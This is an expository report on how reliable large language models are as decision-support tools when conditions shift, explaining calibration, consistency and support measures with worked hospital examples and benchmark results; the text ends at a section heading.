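# Reliability of Large Language Models as Decision-Support Tools under Distribution Shift

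## What reliable decision support requires, and how conditions can change

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People and organisations now ask these programs practical questions, such as whether a patient needs a specialist or how likely a supplier is to fail before a contract ends. In decision support, a person uses the model's advice, forecast or risk estimate to help make a decision. Whether they should rely on that output depends on both the model and the circumstances, because developers train and test a model under one set of conditions and users consult it under another. This difference is called distribution shift.

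### How a language model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again until the answer is complete. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that govern this computation. During pretraining, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI. Post-training then fits the model to its uses. Developers may train it on examples from one field, or reward outputs that human raters prefer or that a computer can verify, as with mathematics and program code.

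The probabilities a language model uses to generate an answer are probabilities of text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that they reflect how plausible an answer is under the training data and need not relate to the task at hand. A probability stated in the answer, such as "there is a 30% chance of a surge", is also a string of tokens, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that surges follow 30% of such statements. The only way to find out is to compare the statements with what happens.

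Ordinary use does not change a model's weights, so each model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and warns that answers about later events may be inaccurate. A single date can mislead, though. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which the answers got worse. Claude Sonnet 4's answers got worse at two points, February 2023 and December 2024, although Anthropic had declared a single cutoff of January 2025. xAI's Grok-4 gave its own cutoff as November 2023, a year earlier than the date that xAI declares and the test supports. Access to a search engine only partly helps, because a system may not treat a question as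 time-sensitive or may retrieve incomplete results.

### Advice, forecasts and risk estimates

A forecast gives the chance of a particular future event, such as a surge of patients next weekend. A risk estimate gives the chance of an outcome for a case with certain features, such as a 55-year-old smoker's chance of heart disease within ten years. One checks it against the records of many similar people. Advice names an action, and good advice requires both a probability and a judgement of how good or bad each outcome would be. An accurate prediction can also be useless for decisions. *Practical guide to building machine learning-based clinical prediction models using imbalanced datasets* describes a model that predicts deaths well, but knowing the risk would not change what anyone does.

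Suppose a hospital must decide whether to open extra beds before a possible surge in patients. Opening them costs 1 unit whether or not the surge comes. If it comes and the beds are closed, the hospital loses 5 units. If the chance of a surge is *p*, keeping the beds closed costs 5*p* on average, so the hospital should open them when 5*p* exceeds 1, or when *p* is above 20%. Weather forecasters have long used this rule. *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) states it in general form, where a protective measure with cost *C* against a loss *L* is worth taking when the probability of the event exceeds *C*/*L*.

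Now suppose that the true chance is 30% and a model gives 10%. A manager who acts on this figure without knowing how reliable it is takes it "at face value" (*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, 2015) and waits. The expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, compared with 1 for opening the beds. The manager's budget is also wrong, because at 10% waiting appears to cost only 0.5. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) calls the difference between the cost a forecast implies and the cost its users bear the "cost gap", which here is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

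How much an error in the probability matters depends on the hospital's threshold for acting. Had the model given 25%, or even 60%, the hospital would have correctly opened the beds, at a cost of 1 unit. A second hospital, with spare capacity nearby, might lose only 2 units in an unexpected surge. Its threshold is therefore 50%, and it is right to wait whether the probability is 10% or 30%. Both hospitals can use a stated probability, but the recommendation "open the beds" assumes a particular set of costs, and the reader may be unable to tell whose they are.

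### Five qualities of a reliable answer

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that the average success rate leaves out most of what a user needs to know. Two systems can have the same rate when one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails at random, but a user can learn which tasks to avoid only with the first. For advice and forecasts, five qualities need separate names. The table illustrates each quality with an invented case in which the other four are missing or weak.

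| Quality | Meaning | A case of it without the others |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of answers that are right | A model gets 90 of 100 questions right. It attaches 60% to every answer, cites guidelines that do not exist, and errs on a different ten questions each time. |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probability and observed frequency | A model picks between two equally common diagnoses as if by tossing a coin, offers no grounds, and gives 50% each time. |
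| Discrimination | How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | Only 20 of 100 answers are right. Those get 95% and the rest get 90%. The answers vary from run to run and rest on no evidence. |
| Consistency | Agreement among answers to the same or logically linked questions | A model gives the same wrong dose every time, at 99% like all its answers, and cites a leaflet that contains a different figure. |
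| Support | Presence of the stated grounds in the available evidence | A folder holds two obsolete protocols that conflict. A model quotes one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, correctly and always at 99%. |

Calibration and discrimination are the easiest pair to confuse, and a medical example shows the difference. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British tools for estimating the ten-year risk of heart and circulatory disease, using a study of two million patients. NICE Framingham discriminated slightly better, scoring 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it overestimated the risk, so at a treatment threshold of 20% it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

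*Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* makes the same point by imagining that every predicted risk is divided by five. The patients stay in the same order, so discrimination is unchanged, but a patient whose predicted risk was 20% is now at 4%, below a treatment threshold of 5%. Ranking is enough when a hospital has one spare nurse and wants to know which ward needs her most, but calibration matters when the decision depends on a fixed threshold, as with the beds.

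Consistency applies to related questions as well as repeated ones. The chance of a surge on Saturday cannot exceed the chance of a surge at some point in the weekend, so if a model gives 30% for the first and 20% for the second, at least one estimate is wrong, whatever happens on Saturday. Support can also be checked before the outcome is known, because the manager can open the cited document on Friday. Advice whose stated grounds are absent from the evidence or contradicted by it is an unsupported recommendation, which the research literature often calls a "hallucination". Such advice may still turn out to be right, and a faithful summary of a protocol may turn out to be wrong if the protocol is obsolete.

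### Kinds of distribution shift

Yang and colleagues classify distribution shifts by what changes between training and use. Here, *x* is the input (the question, the document, the patient's details) and *y* is the correct answer or the outcome.

In **covariate shift**, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same. *What Distribution Shift Looks Like in Everyday LLM Use* gives the example of a university that tests an assistant on clean English abstracts, after which students upload badly scanned articles and ask about them in a mixture of English and Spanish. A poor scan may change the model's summary of an article even though the correct summary is the same. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that broad training gives language models some resilience to mild changes of this sort, but that performance can fall abruptly with a different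 language or highly specialised jargon.

**Label shift** is a change in base rates, in which an outcome becomes more or less common but cases with that outcome look the same as before. The effect on probabilities can be large. Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. A patient with the symptom has a 67% chance of having the disease where 20% of patients have it, but a 14% chance where 2% do. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a tool that predicts coronary artery aneurysms in Kawasaki disease. The aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of patients in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou, and the tool's probabilities were inaccurate until the researchers adjusted for the difference.

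**Concept shift** changes which answer is correct for the same facts. For example, a word of disapproval becomes slang for praise, or a regulator lowers a limit. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, whether blood lead levels of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers require intervention. The answer relied on outdated American workplace standards with higher thresholds, omitted the European rules of February 2024 that had made 15 the limit, and gave no hint that the information might be old.

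*Drift Happens* (2026) describes how all three can occur together over time. For the hospital, a new winter may bring older patients, more admissions per hundred arrivals, and a new drug that lets some patients go home. The answer to a question can also change even when its wording doesn't. Yang and colleagues note that a model from before 2023 may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami when asked which team Lionel Messi plays for.

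Lastly, the deployed system can change. Users rarely interact with a model alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes ChatGPT as a combination of several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access, and developers continue to update such systems after release. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) finds that most providers leave the weights of a named version unchanged after release. However, the developer's standing instructions to the model and the documents it searches can still change. A hospital that tested an assistant in spring may therefore be using a different system by autumn, even if its staff have not changed any settings.

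### Why "out of distribution" is hard to establish

Calling a case out of distribution means comparing it with the training data, which anyone can do for a conventional risk tool. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked heart arteries that was developed using data from 5,677 patients at 18 centres. The published figures show a shift in how common the condition was, from 31% of those patients to 44% of the patients in Innsbruck on whom researchers tested the model.

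Users of the leading language models have no such figures. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens and describes it in broad categories such as general web content, technical documentation and source code. It names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The European Union's AI Act requires such summaries. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from researchers at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 of them, along with 46 models that appear to lack one. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, though a few smaller developers earn top marks. AIAL complained in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most providers did not say which version of Common Crawl they had used and that none listed the websites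 they had crawled. A hospital cannot learn from such a summary whether the training text included its own admission protocol or one very like it.

Some researchers therefore study models whose training data they can see. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then introduced mistakes that would be new to a model trained only on the original stories. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, used only models with open training data to check whether its items were unfamiliar. Both approaches give more certainty about what is new to the models studied, but neither can establish what is new to a commercial model.

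Testing a model on events that happened after its training partly avoids this problem, since it cannot have trained on reports of them. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that a stated cutoff does not guarantee this, because material from human raters may be more recent and the developer's standing instructions can include later facts. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released on 23 July 2026, refers to datasets with varying cutoffs and some data from as late as that month. Recent events also need not be unusual, since next January's flu wave, for example, will probably look much like the last one.

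Distribution shift is also hard to measure in text, because a question in plain English has no agreed list of features to tabulate, as a patient's age and blood pressure can be. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) therefore use indirect measures in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They scored the similarity between groups of real queries to OpenAI's models, with values near 0 for very different groups. The average was 0.54 between earlier and later queries and only 0.05 between queries from different places. They then trained small open models on one group's queries and compared each with a matching model trained on queries from the group that would be using it, with GPT-4o judging the answers. The model trained on the other group's queries lost 73% of the comparisons on average. A losing answer may still have been adequate, so this figure does not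 measure how many answers were wrong or how far quality fell. It does show that training on one group's queries carries over poorly to another group, at least for small models that learn from such queries.

Seegmiller and Preum could measure the shift because they had chosen the fine-tuning data themselves. An organisation that buys a finished model doesn't know what data was used, but it can compare its own test questions with the ones its staff later ask. If a hospital tested an assistant on typed referral letters and its wards now send photographs of handwritten notes, the test score no longer measures how well the assistant handles the work, whatever the training data contained.

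## How calibration is measured

Measuring calibration requires a confidence figure for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer was right. Most benchmarks already supply the judgement, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, so developers could publish calibration results beside accuracy with little extra effort. Few developers do this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. An organisation that wants to know how often a model is right when it reports 90% confidence will usually have to measure this itself. It must first choose which confidence figure to use, because there are several ways to get one and they can give different results.

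### Obtaining a confidence figure

Multiplying together a model's probabilities for the tokens in its answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

*P*(answer) = *P*(token 1) × *P*(token 2, given token 1) × … × *P*(last token, given all earlier ones)

Longer answers get lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens. Ten tokens at 95% each multiply to about 60%, and twenty to about 36%. A common correction for an answer of *T* tokens is to take the *T*th root of the product, which gives 95% in both cases.

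Token probabilities require almost no extra computation, since the model computes them anyway, but the developer has to release them. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, states that they are available only with reasoning switched off, which is not possible in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface to Claude that ignores requests for them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt was told that Gemini 3.X models no longer return them.

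Users can ask a model to state its confidence as part of the answer. This verbalised confidence works with any model and adds only a few tokens, but the figures tend to be high and round. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, put 3,136 questions to six models and asked for a figure from 0 to 100 with each answer. Each model's three most common figures made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. For every model, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the scale from 0 to 100.

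A model's measured calibration also depends partly on how the prompt asks for confidence. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, compared prompts that asked for a single answer with a confidence figure, two candidate answers with a figure each, or all plausible answers with probabilities that add up to 100%. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 got about 72% right with all three prompts, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 26 percentage points with the single answer, 18 with two candidates and 14 with the full list. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that even accurate figures may mislead readers if the wording around them sounds unnatural.

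Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. This requires only the model's text, but generating five answers takes about five times as much computation as generating one, and a model that repeats the same mistake will look certain. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on Llama 3.2, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. On school arithmetic problems, the model's verbalised confidence averaged 98.8%, although only 65% of its answers were right. On trivia questions, agreement among five samples separated right from wrong answers better than verbalised confidence did, and token probabilities did better still. The comparison is rough because the model generated new answers for each method, and its accuracy on the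 trivia questions varied between 50% and 61%.

Agreement is harder to judge when answers are whole sentences, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ only in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by grouping answers by meaning. Their procedure samples ten answers to a question and uses a language model to check each pair. If each answer implies the other, the two go into the same group. The semantic entropy is then

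*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of group *k*. It is 0 if all ten answers mean the same. If seven name one protein as a drug's target and three name another, it is 0.61, and ten different meanings would give 2.30. The standard version weights answers by their token probabilities, but a version that only counts them performed about as well.

Semantic entropy scored 0.79 on average at identifying wrong answers across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings and 0.5 for chance. Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that a model makes every time, and it can raise false alarms when it groups answers too finely. In one example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began.

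Farquhar and colleagues also tested a probe, a small statistical model that predicts whether a language model's answer is right from its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its output). A trained probe takes little extra computation, but training one requires access to the activations and a set of answers marked right or wrong. Their probe scored 0.69 and did worse on questions unlike those it had trained on. Users of commercial models can't use many such methods because they lack the necessary access. Of the 27 methods that *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) evaluates, 16 need token probabilities or other internal data and so work only on open models.

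Several of these methods produce a score that someone must convert into a probability. Hobelsberger and colleagues converted token probabilities into confidence by rescaling them to span 0 to 1 within each set of test questions. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses a formula that gives a confidence of 1 when entropy is zero and lower values as entropy rises. Neither conversion ensures that 80% of the answers given a confidence of 0.8 are right. If the resulting confidence is badly calibrated, the conversion may be the cause, even when the score ranks the answers well.

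### Scoring confidence against results

Suppose an assistant makes twenty recommendations to a hospital. It states 90% confidence in ten of them, of which seven prove right, and 60% confidence in the other ten, of which six prove right.

A reliability diagram plots these results, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share that proved correct on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the 60% group lies on the diagonal, but the 90% group lies 20 points below it, which indicates overconfidence.

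The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n*ₖ is the number in bin *k*, *c*ₖ is their average confidence, and *a*ₖ is the share that are correct. For the assistant, ECE = ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

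The Brier score needs no bins. It takes the difference between each stated probability *p*ᵢ and the result *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then squares the differences and averages them:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60% confidence, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The assistant's score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36)/20 = 0.245. Lower scores are better.

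The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is *q* and the model states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Only the second term depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so overstating and understating the probability both make the expected score worse.

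Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe a way of splitting the Brier score that dates from 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its success rate, so lower is better despite the name. For the assistant it is ½ × 0.20² = 0.02. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall rate. The groups' rates are 70% and 60% and the overall rate is 65%, so resolution is 0.05² = 0.0025. Uncertainty depends only on the overall rate and is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, which is 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245.

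Suppose a second assistant makes the same twenty recommendations but attaches 65% confidence to each. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.2275, both better than the first assistant's. But because its confidence never varies, it can't help a manager who has time to check only ten recommendations choose which ones. The first assistant helps a little, because the ten recommendations it gave 60% contain four of the seven errors, whereas ten picked at random would contain 3.5 on average.

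AUROC measures this ability to rank. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = *P*(*c*⁺ > *c*⁻) + ½ *P*(*c*⁺ = *c*⁻)

where *c*⁺ is the confidence of the right answer and *c*⁻ that of the wrong one. The assistant's 13 right and 7 wrong recommendations make 91 pairs. The right one has higher confidence in 28 pairs and the same confidence in 45, so AUROC is (28 + 22.5)/91 = 0.55. An assistant that always gives 65% produces nothing but ties and gets 0.5.

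The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. If *r*ᵢ is the probability given to what actually happened, which is *p*ᵢ for a right answer and 1 − *p*ᵢ for a wrong one, then

Logarithmic score = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *r*ᵢ

As with the Brier score, a lower log loss is better, but log loss penalizes confident errors far more heavily. A wrong answer scores 2.30 at 90% confidence, 4.61 at 99%, and infinity at 100%, whereas the Brier score is at most 1.

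| Confidence attached to the same twenty recommendations | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for ten, 60% for ten | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.719 | 0.55 |
| 65% for all | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.647 | 0.50 |
| 70% for ten, 60% for ten | 0 | 0.225 | 0.642 | 0.55 |

The last row shows the first assistant with its 90% corrected to 70%. The correction removes the calibration error and leaves the ranking unchanged. The assistant now scores better than the constant 65%, but only by 0.0025, which is its resolution. Methods that return a set of possible answers, such as conformal prediction, need a different measure called coverage, which is the share of sets that contain the true answer.

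### Where the measures mislead

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the researcher draws the bins, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. If a model makes ten recommendations at 60% confidence, of which eight are right, and ten at 90%, of which seven are right, bins ten points wide give an ECE of 0.20. A single bin from 50% to 100% gives an ECE of 0, because average confidence and average accuracy are both 75%.

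When bins have equal width, some may contain very few answers, so *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts an equal number of answers in each. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. But extra bins add little when a model gives the same three confidence figures most of the time, as Dai and Wang found.

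The choice of bins doesn't always matter much. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports an ECE between 0.133 and 0.156 for the same confidence figures under five binning rules, and two corrected versions beat the original under every rule. Lin and colleagues warn that in other cases the binning rule can change which method scores better. It therefore helps to also publish the Brier score, which doesn't use bins.

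Small samples exaggerate calibration error. Even a perfectly calibrated assistant will not get exactly nine out of ten and six out of ten right every month, and ECE counts every chance deviation as error, whether it is above or below the expected rate. For twenty recommendations split like the hospital's, a perfectly calibrated assistant would have an average ECE of about 0.095, so the 0.10 in the example is almost no evidence of a fault. The 90% group alone gives slightly stronger evidence, since a calibrated assistant would get seven or fewer of those ten right only about 7% of the time. The hospital would need hundreds of judged recommendations to draw firmer conclusions.

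Rare outcomes can make a useless tool look good. Suppose that patient surges occur on two weekends out of 100. A tool that always gives 0% has an ECE and a Brier score of only 0.02. Another tool gives 25% before eight weekends, including the two with surges, and 0% before the rest. Its Brier score is 0.015, which is barely better. But at the hospital described earlier, where opening extra beds costs 1 unit and an unprepared surge costs 5, following the second tool costs 8 units over the 100 weekends, compared with 10 for never opening the beds. The logarithmic score does reveal the first tool's failure, because that tool gave a 0% chance to surges that happened. Similarly, *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence gives a deceptively low ECE when nearly all of a model's answers are right.

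An average can also hide poor calibration for some groups of users. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 80 are right, so that ECE is 0. If 90 of the questions were in English and 76 of those answers were right, then only 4 of the 10 answers in other languages were right. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that Llama 3 was much worse calibrated in other languages than in English, with an ECE of about 0.23 outside English for any number of bins from 10 to 25. Llama 3's ECE was worst in Chinese, but its Brier score there was nearly the best outside English. The paper advises disregarding calibration figures for any language in which accuracy is no better than chance.

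Calibration can also differ between the early and late steps of a task. Lin and colleagues followed AI agents for up to 50 steps as they carried out tasks, and found that averages over whole runs hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. They also show that good calibration at each step does not ensure good calibration for the whole task. Suppose a plan has two steps, and a perfectly calibrated estimate gives each a 50% chance of success. Multiplying the two figures gives the plan a 25% chance, but the true chance is 50% if both steps depend on the same event, such as one delivery arriving on time, and zero if one step works only when the other fails.

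All of these measures depend on answers being correctly labelled right or wrong. It is reasonable to assume this for multiple-choice questions, but someone has to judge whether a page of advice was right, and researchers often use another language model for this. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* relied on such labels and checked them against a second model. The two models agreed on 1,028 of 1,065 items, and dropping the other 37 changed the ECE only from 0.143 to 0.138. But two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a check by an expert.

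### A measurement in practice: ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, a test from July 2026, shows how these choices work out with commercial models. In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and ran the whole set three times. The first author wrote the questions without help from a language model, and the team has kept them private so that they do not end up in training data. There were 50 of each kind:

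- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- calculations in which a small slip gives a plausible wrong answer
- exact words from well-known books
- facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day

Each question had four options. The prompt contained instructions to give an answer and the probability that it was correct, with a note that 25 would mean a random guess. Guessing at random and always giving 25% yields an expected Brier score of ¼ × 0.75² + ¾ × 0.25² = 0.1875.

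Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated. It got 82.7% of the questions right with an ECE of 0.086, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 76.0% right with a lower ECE of 0.069.

The three-part split of the Brier score shows how the two models could tie. Gemini answered 82.7% of questions correctly, so its uncertainty term is 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, which is the score it would have received by giving its average accuracy as its confidence every time. Claude's uncertainty term is 0.182. Compared with these baselines, Claude's confidence figures improved its score by 0.079 and Gemini's by only 0.040. The ECE differences are less certain because Gemini's ECE varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.019, about as large as the gap between the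 two models.

Five of the fifteen models scored worse than 0.1875, the score of a guesser who always gives 25% confidence, but a user would not necessarily do better with guesses. The guesser scores well by correctly doubting answers that are mostly wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191 with 67% of its answers right. It would have scored 0.220 by giving 67% every time, so its confidence figures did carry information. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 55% of its answers right, and its confidence figures made its score worse than the 0.247 it would have received by always giving 55%. A model could even get a perfect 0 by always choosing an option it could rule out and giving it 0% confidence. When each model is scored on its own answers, the Brier score means little without the model's accuracy. This problem does not arise when all forecasters give probabilities for the same events, as in contests that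 compare them with one another or with a market price.

Refusals complicate the comparison further. Excluding them would make a model that declines the hardest questions look better than it is, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues say that they counted each refusal or unreadable reply as a random answer with 25% confidence. However, their results table gives the number of answers without refusals, so it is unclear whether the scores include them. The difference matters most for GPT-5 Nano, which refused 18.7% of the time. If its score of 0.133 covers only the 488 answers it gave, adding the 112 refusals at 0.1875 each would raise it to 0.143. Most of the refusals on word-lookup questions concerned copyright, so the 25% does not represent the model's doubt about the answer. Hobelsberger and colleagues instead discarded replies that their software could not read.

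For comparison, one human volunteer also answered all 200 questions in a single session, with internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer got 70.5% right, with a Brier score of 0.105 and an ECE of 0.053, lower than any model's. One volunteer's results cannot show how well people in general would do, and trick puzzles and questions about half-remembered novels are a poor guide to how well a doctor or hospital manager judges probabilities at work.

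## How consistency and support are measured

Evaluators can test whether a model's answers are consistent and supported before the outcome is known. A hospital that asks a model in November about a surge in January can run both tests at once, but must wait until February to compute a calibration score. The survey *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) recommends checking consistency, support, calibration and safety in systems that advise on individual patients.

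### Repeating and rewording a question

The simplest test is to ask a model the same question several times in separate sessions. The answers can differ because the software usually picks tokens partly at random. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models each of 150 medical exam questions ten times and counted the share of runs that gave the same answer. The average share ranged from 73% for OpenBioLLM, a small biomedical model, to 96% for MedGemma, a medical model from Google.

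A consistency score depends on how one counts agreement. If seven of ten runs recommend a scan and three recommend waiting, 70% of the runs give the most common answer, but only 24 of the 45 possible pairs of runs (53%) agree.

Bolla and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini reword each question in three ways without changing the clinical details. The models kept their original answer in 49% to 90% of cases. But some of the changes would have happened without any rewording. GLM-4.7-Flash kept its answer for 70% of the reworded questions, but its answers agreed only 83% of the time when the original question was repeated. A rewording test therefore needs repeats of the original question for comparison. Someone also has to check that the new wording means the same thing.

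Models can agree on an answer without agreeing on the reasons. The models also listed the clinical concepts behind each answer, and pairs of models that chose the same answer 81% of the time shared only 9% of these concepts. Differences in wording may explain part of this gap, because even repeated runs of a single model shared only 3% to 14% of the concepts.

### Asking logically linked questions

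To find contradictions between a model's answers to different questions, researchers ask about events whose probabilities must satisfy a mathematical rule, then check whether the answers do. Repeating a single question cannot reveal these contradictions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) used ten such rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. The table gives five, with invented answers that break them.

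| Rule | Condition | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | *P*(A) + *P*(not A) = 1 | Surge 60%, no surge 60% |
| Conjunction | *P*(A and B) is no more than the smaller of *P*(A) and *P*(B), and no less than *P*(A) + *P*(B) − 1 | Surge 30%, staff shortage 40%, both 35% |
| Conditional probability | *P*(A) × *P*(B, given A) = *P*(A and B) | Flu wave 50%, surge if there is a flu wave 60%, both 40% |
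| Ordering of deadlines | *P*(A by an earlier date) ≤ *P*(A by a later date) | New vaccine by March 30%, by June 20% |
| Expected evidence | *P*(A) = *P*(A, given B) × *P*(B) + *P*(A, given not B) × *P*(not B) | Flu wave 50%, surge 70% with one and 10% without, surge overall 60% |

A model's probabilities can be consistent with one rule but not another. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that five recent models broke the conjunction rule in at most 10% of English test items, but put probabilities in the wrong order in 28% to 33% of items where the probability should have steadily risen or fallen with a quantity such as a dose.

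The result also depends on how the researcher measures confidence. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B stated for a claim and its negation added up to 105% on average, while its token probabilities added up to 74%.

### The arbitrage measure

One way to measure how badly a model's probabilities contradict each other is to treat them as prices and calculate the guaranteed loss from betting at them. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a surge and 60% to no surge. A bettor using those prices pays 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if there is a surge, and 60 cents for another that returns $1 if there isn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the bettor spends $1.20, gets back $1.00, and loses 20 cents whatever happens.

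With fixed prices, an opponent could sell the model any number of tickets and win without limit. Paleka and colleagues avoid this by using logarithmic scores, here without the minus sign, so higher is better. Suppose the opponent answers 50% to both questions and the surge comes. The opponent's score minus the model's is then:

- on "surge": ln 0.5 − ln 0.6 = −0.182
- on "no surge": ln 0.5 − ln 0.4 = +0.223

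The opponent gains 0.041 nats in total (a nat is the unit for scores in natural logarithms). If no surge comes, the two lines swap values, so the total is the same. No other pair of answers guarantees the opponent a larger gain.

If the model gives *f* to an event and *g* to its opposite, the guaranteed gain is

*V* = −2 ln(√(*f*(1 − *g*)) + √((1 − *f*)*g*))

This measure is zero when *f* and *g* add up to 1. It is 0.010 for answers of 50% and 60%, but 0.057 for 89% and 1%. Both pairs add up to ten points away from 100%, but the logarithmic score penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily.

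The same idea works for any set of linked questions. The opponent chooses the answers *p*ᵢ that make the worst possible result as good as it can be:

*V* = max over *p* of [min over *ω* of Σ (*S*(*p*ᵢ, *ω*ᵢ) − *S*(*f*ᵢ, *ω*ᵢ))]

Here *f*ᵢ are the model's answers, and *ω* ranges over every logically possible combination of outcomes. *S*(*p*, *ω*) is ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not, and a conditional question scores zero when its condition isn't met. In the table's flu example, the model gave 40% for both events happening when its other answers implied 30% (50% × 60%), so *V* is 0.011.

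Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a violation only when *V* reaches 0.01. Some tolerance is sensible, since an election forecast that moves from 48% to 50% between runs is still useful.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

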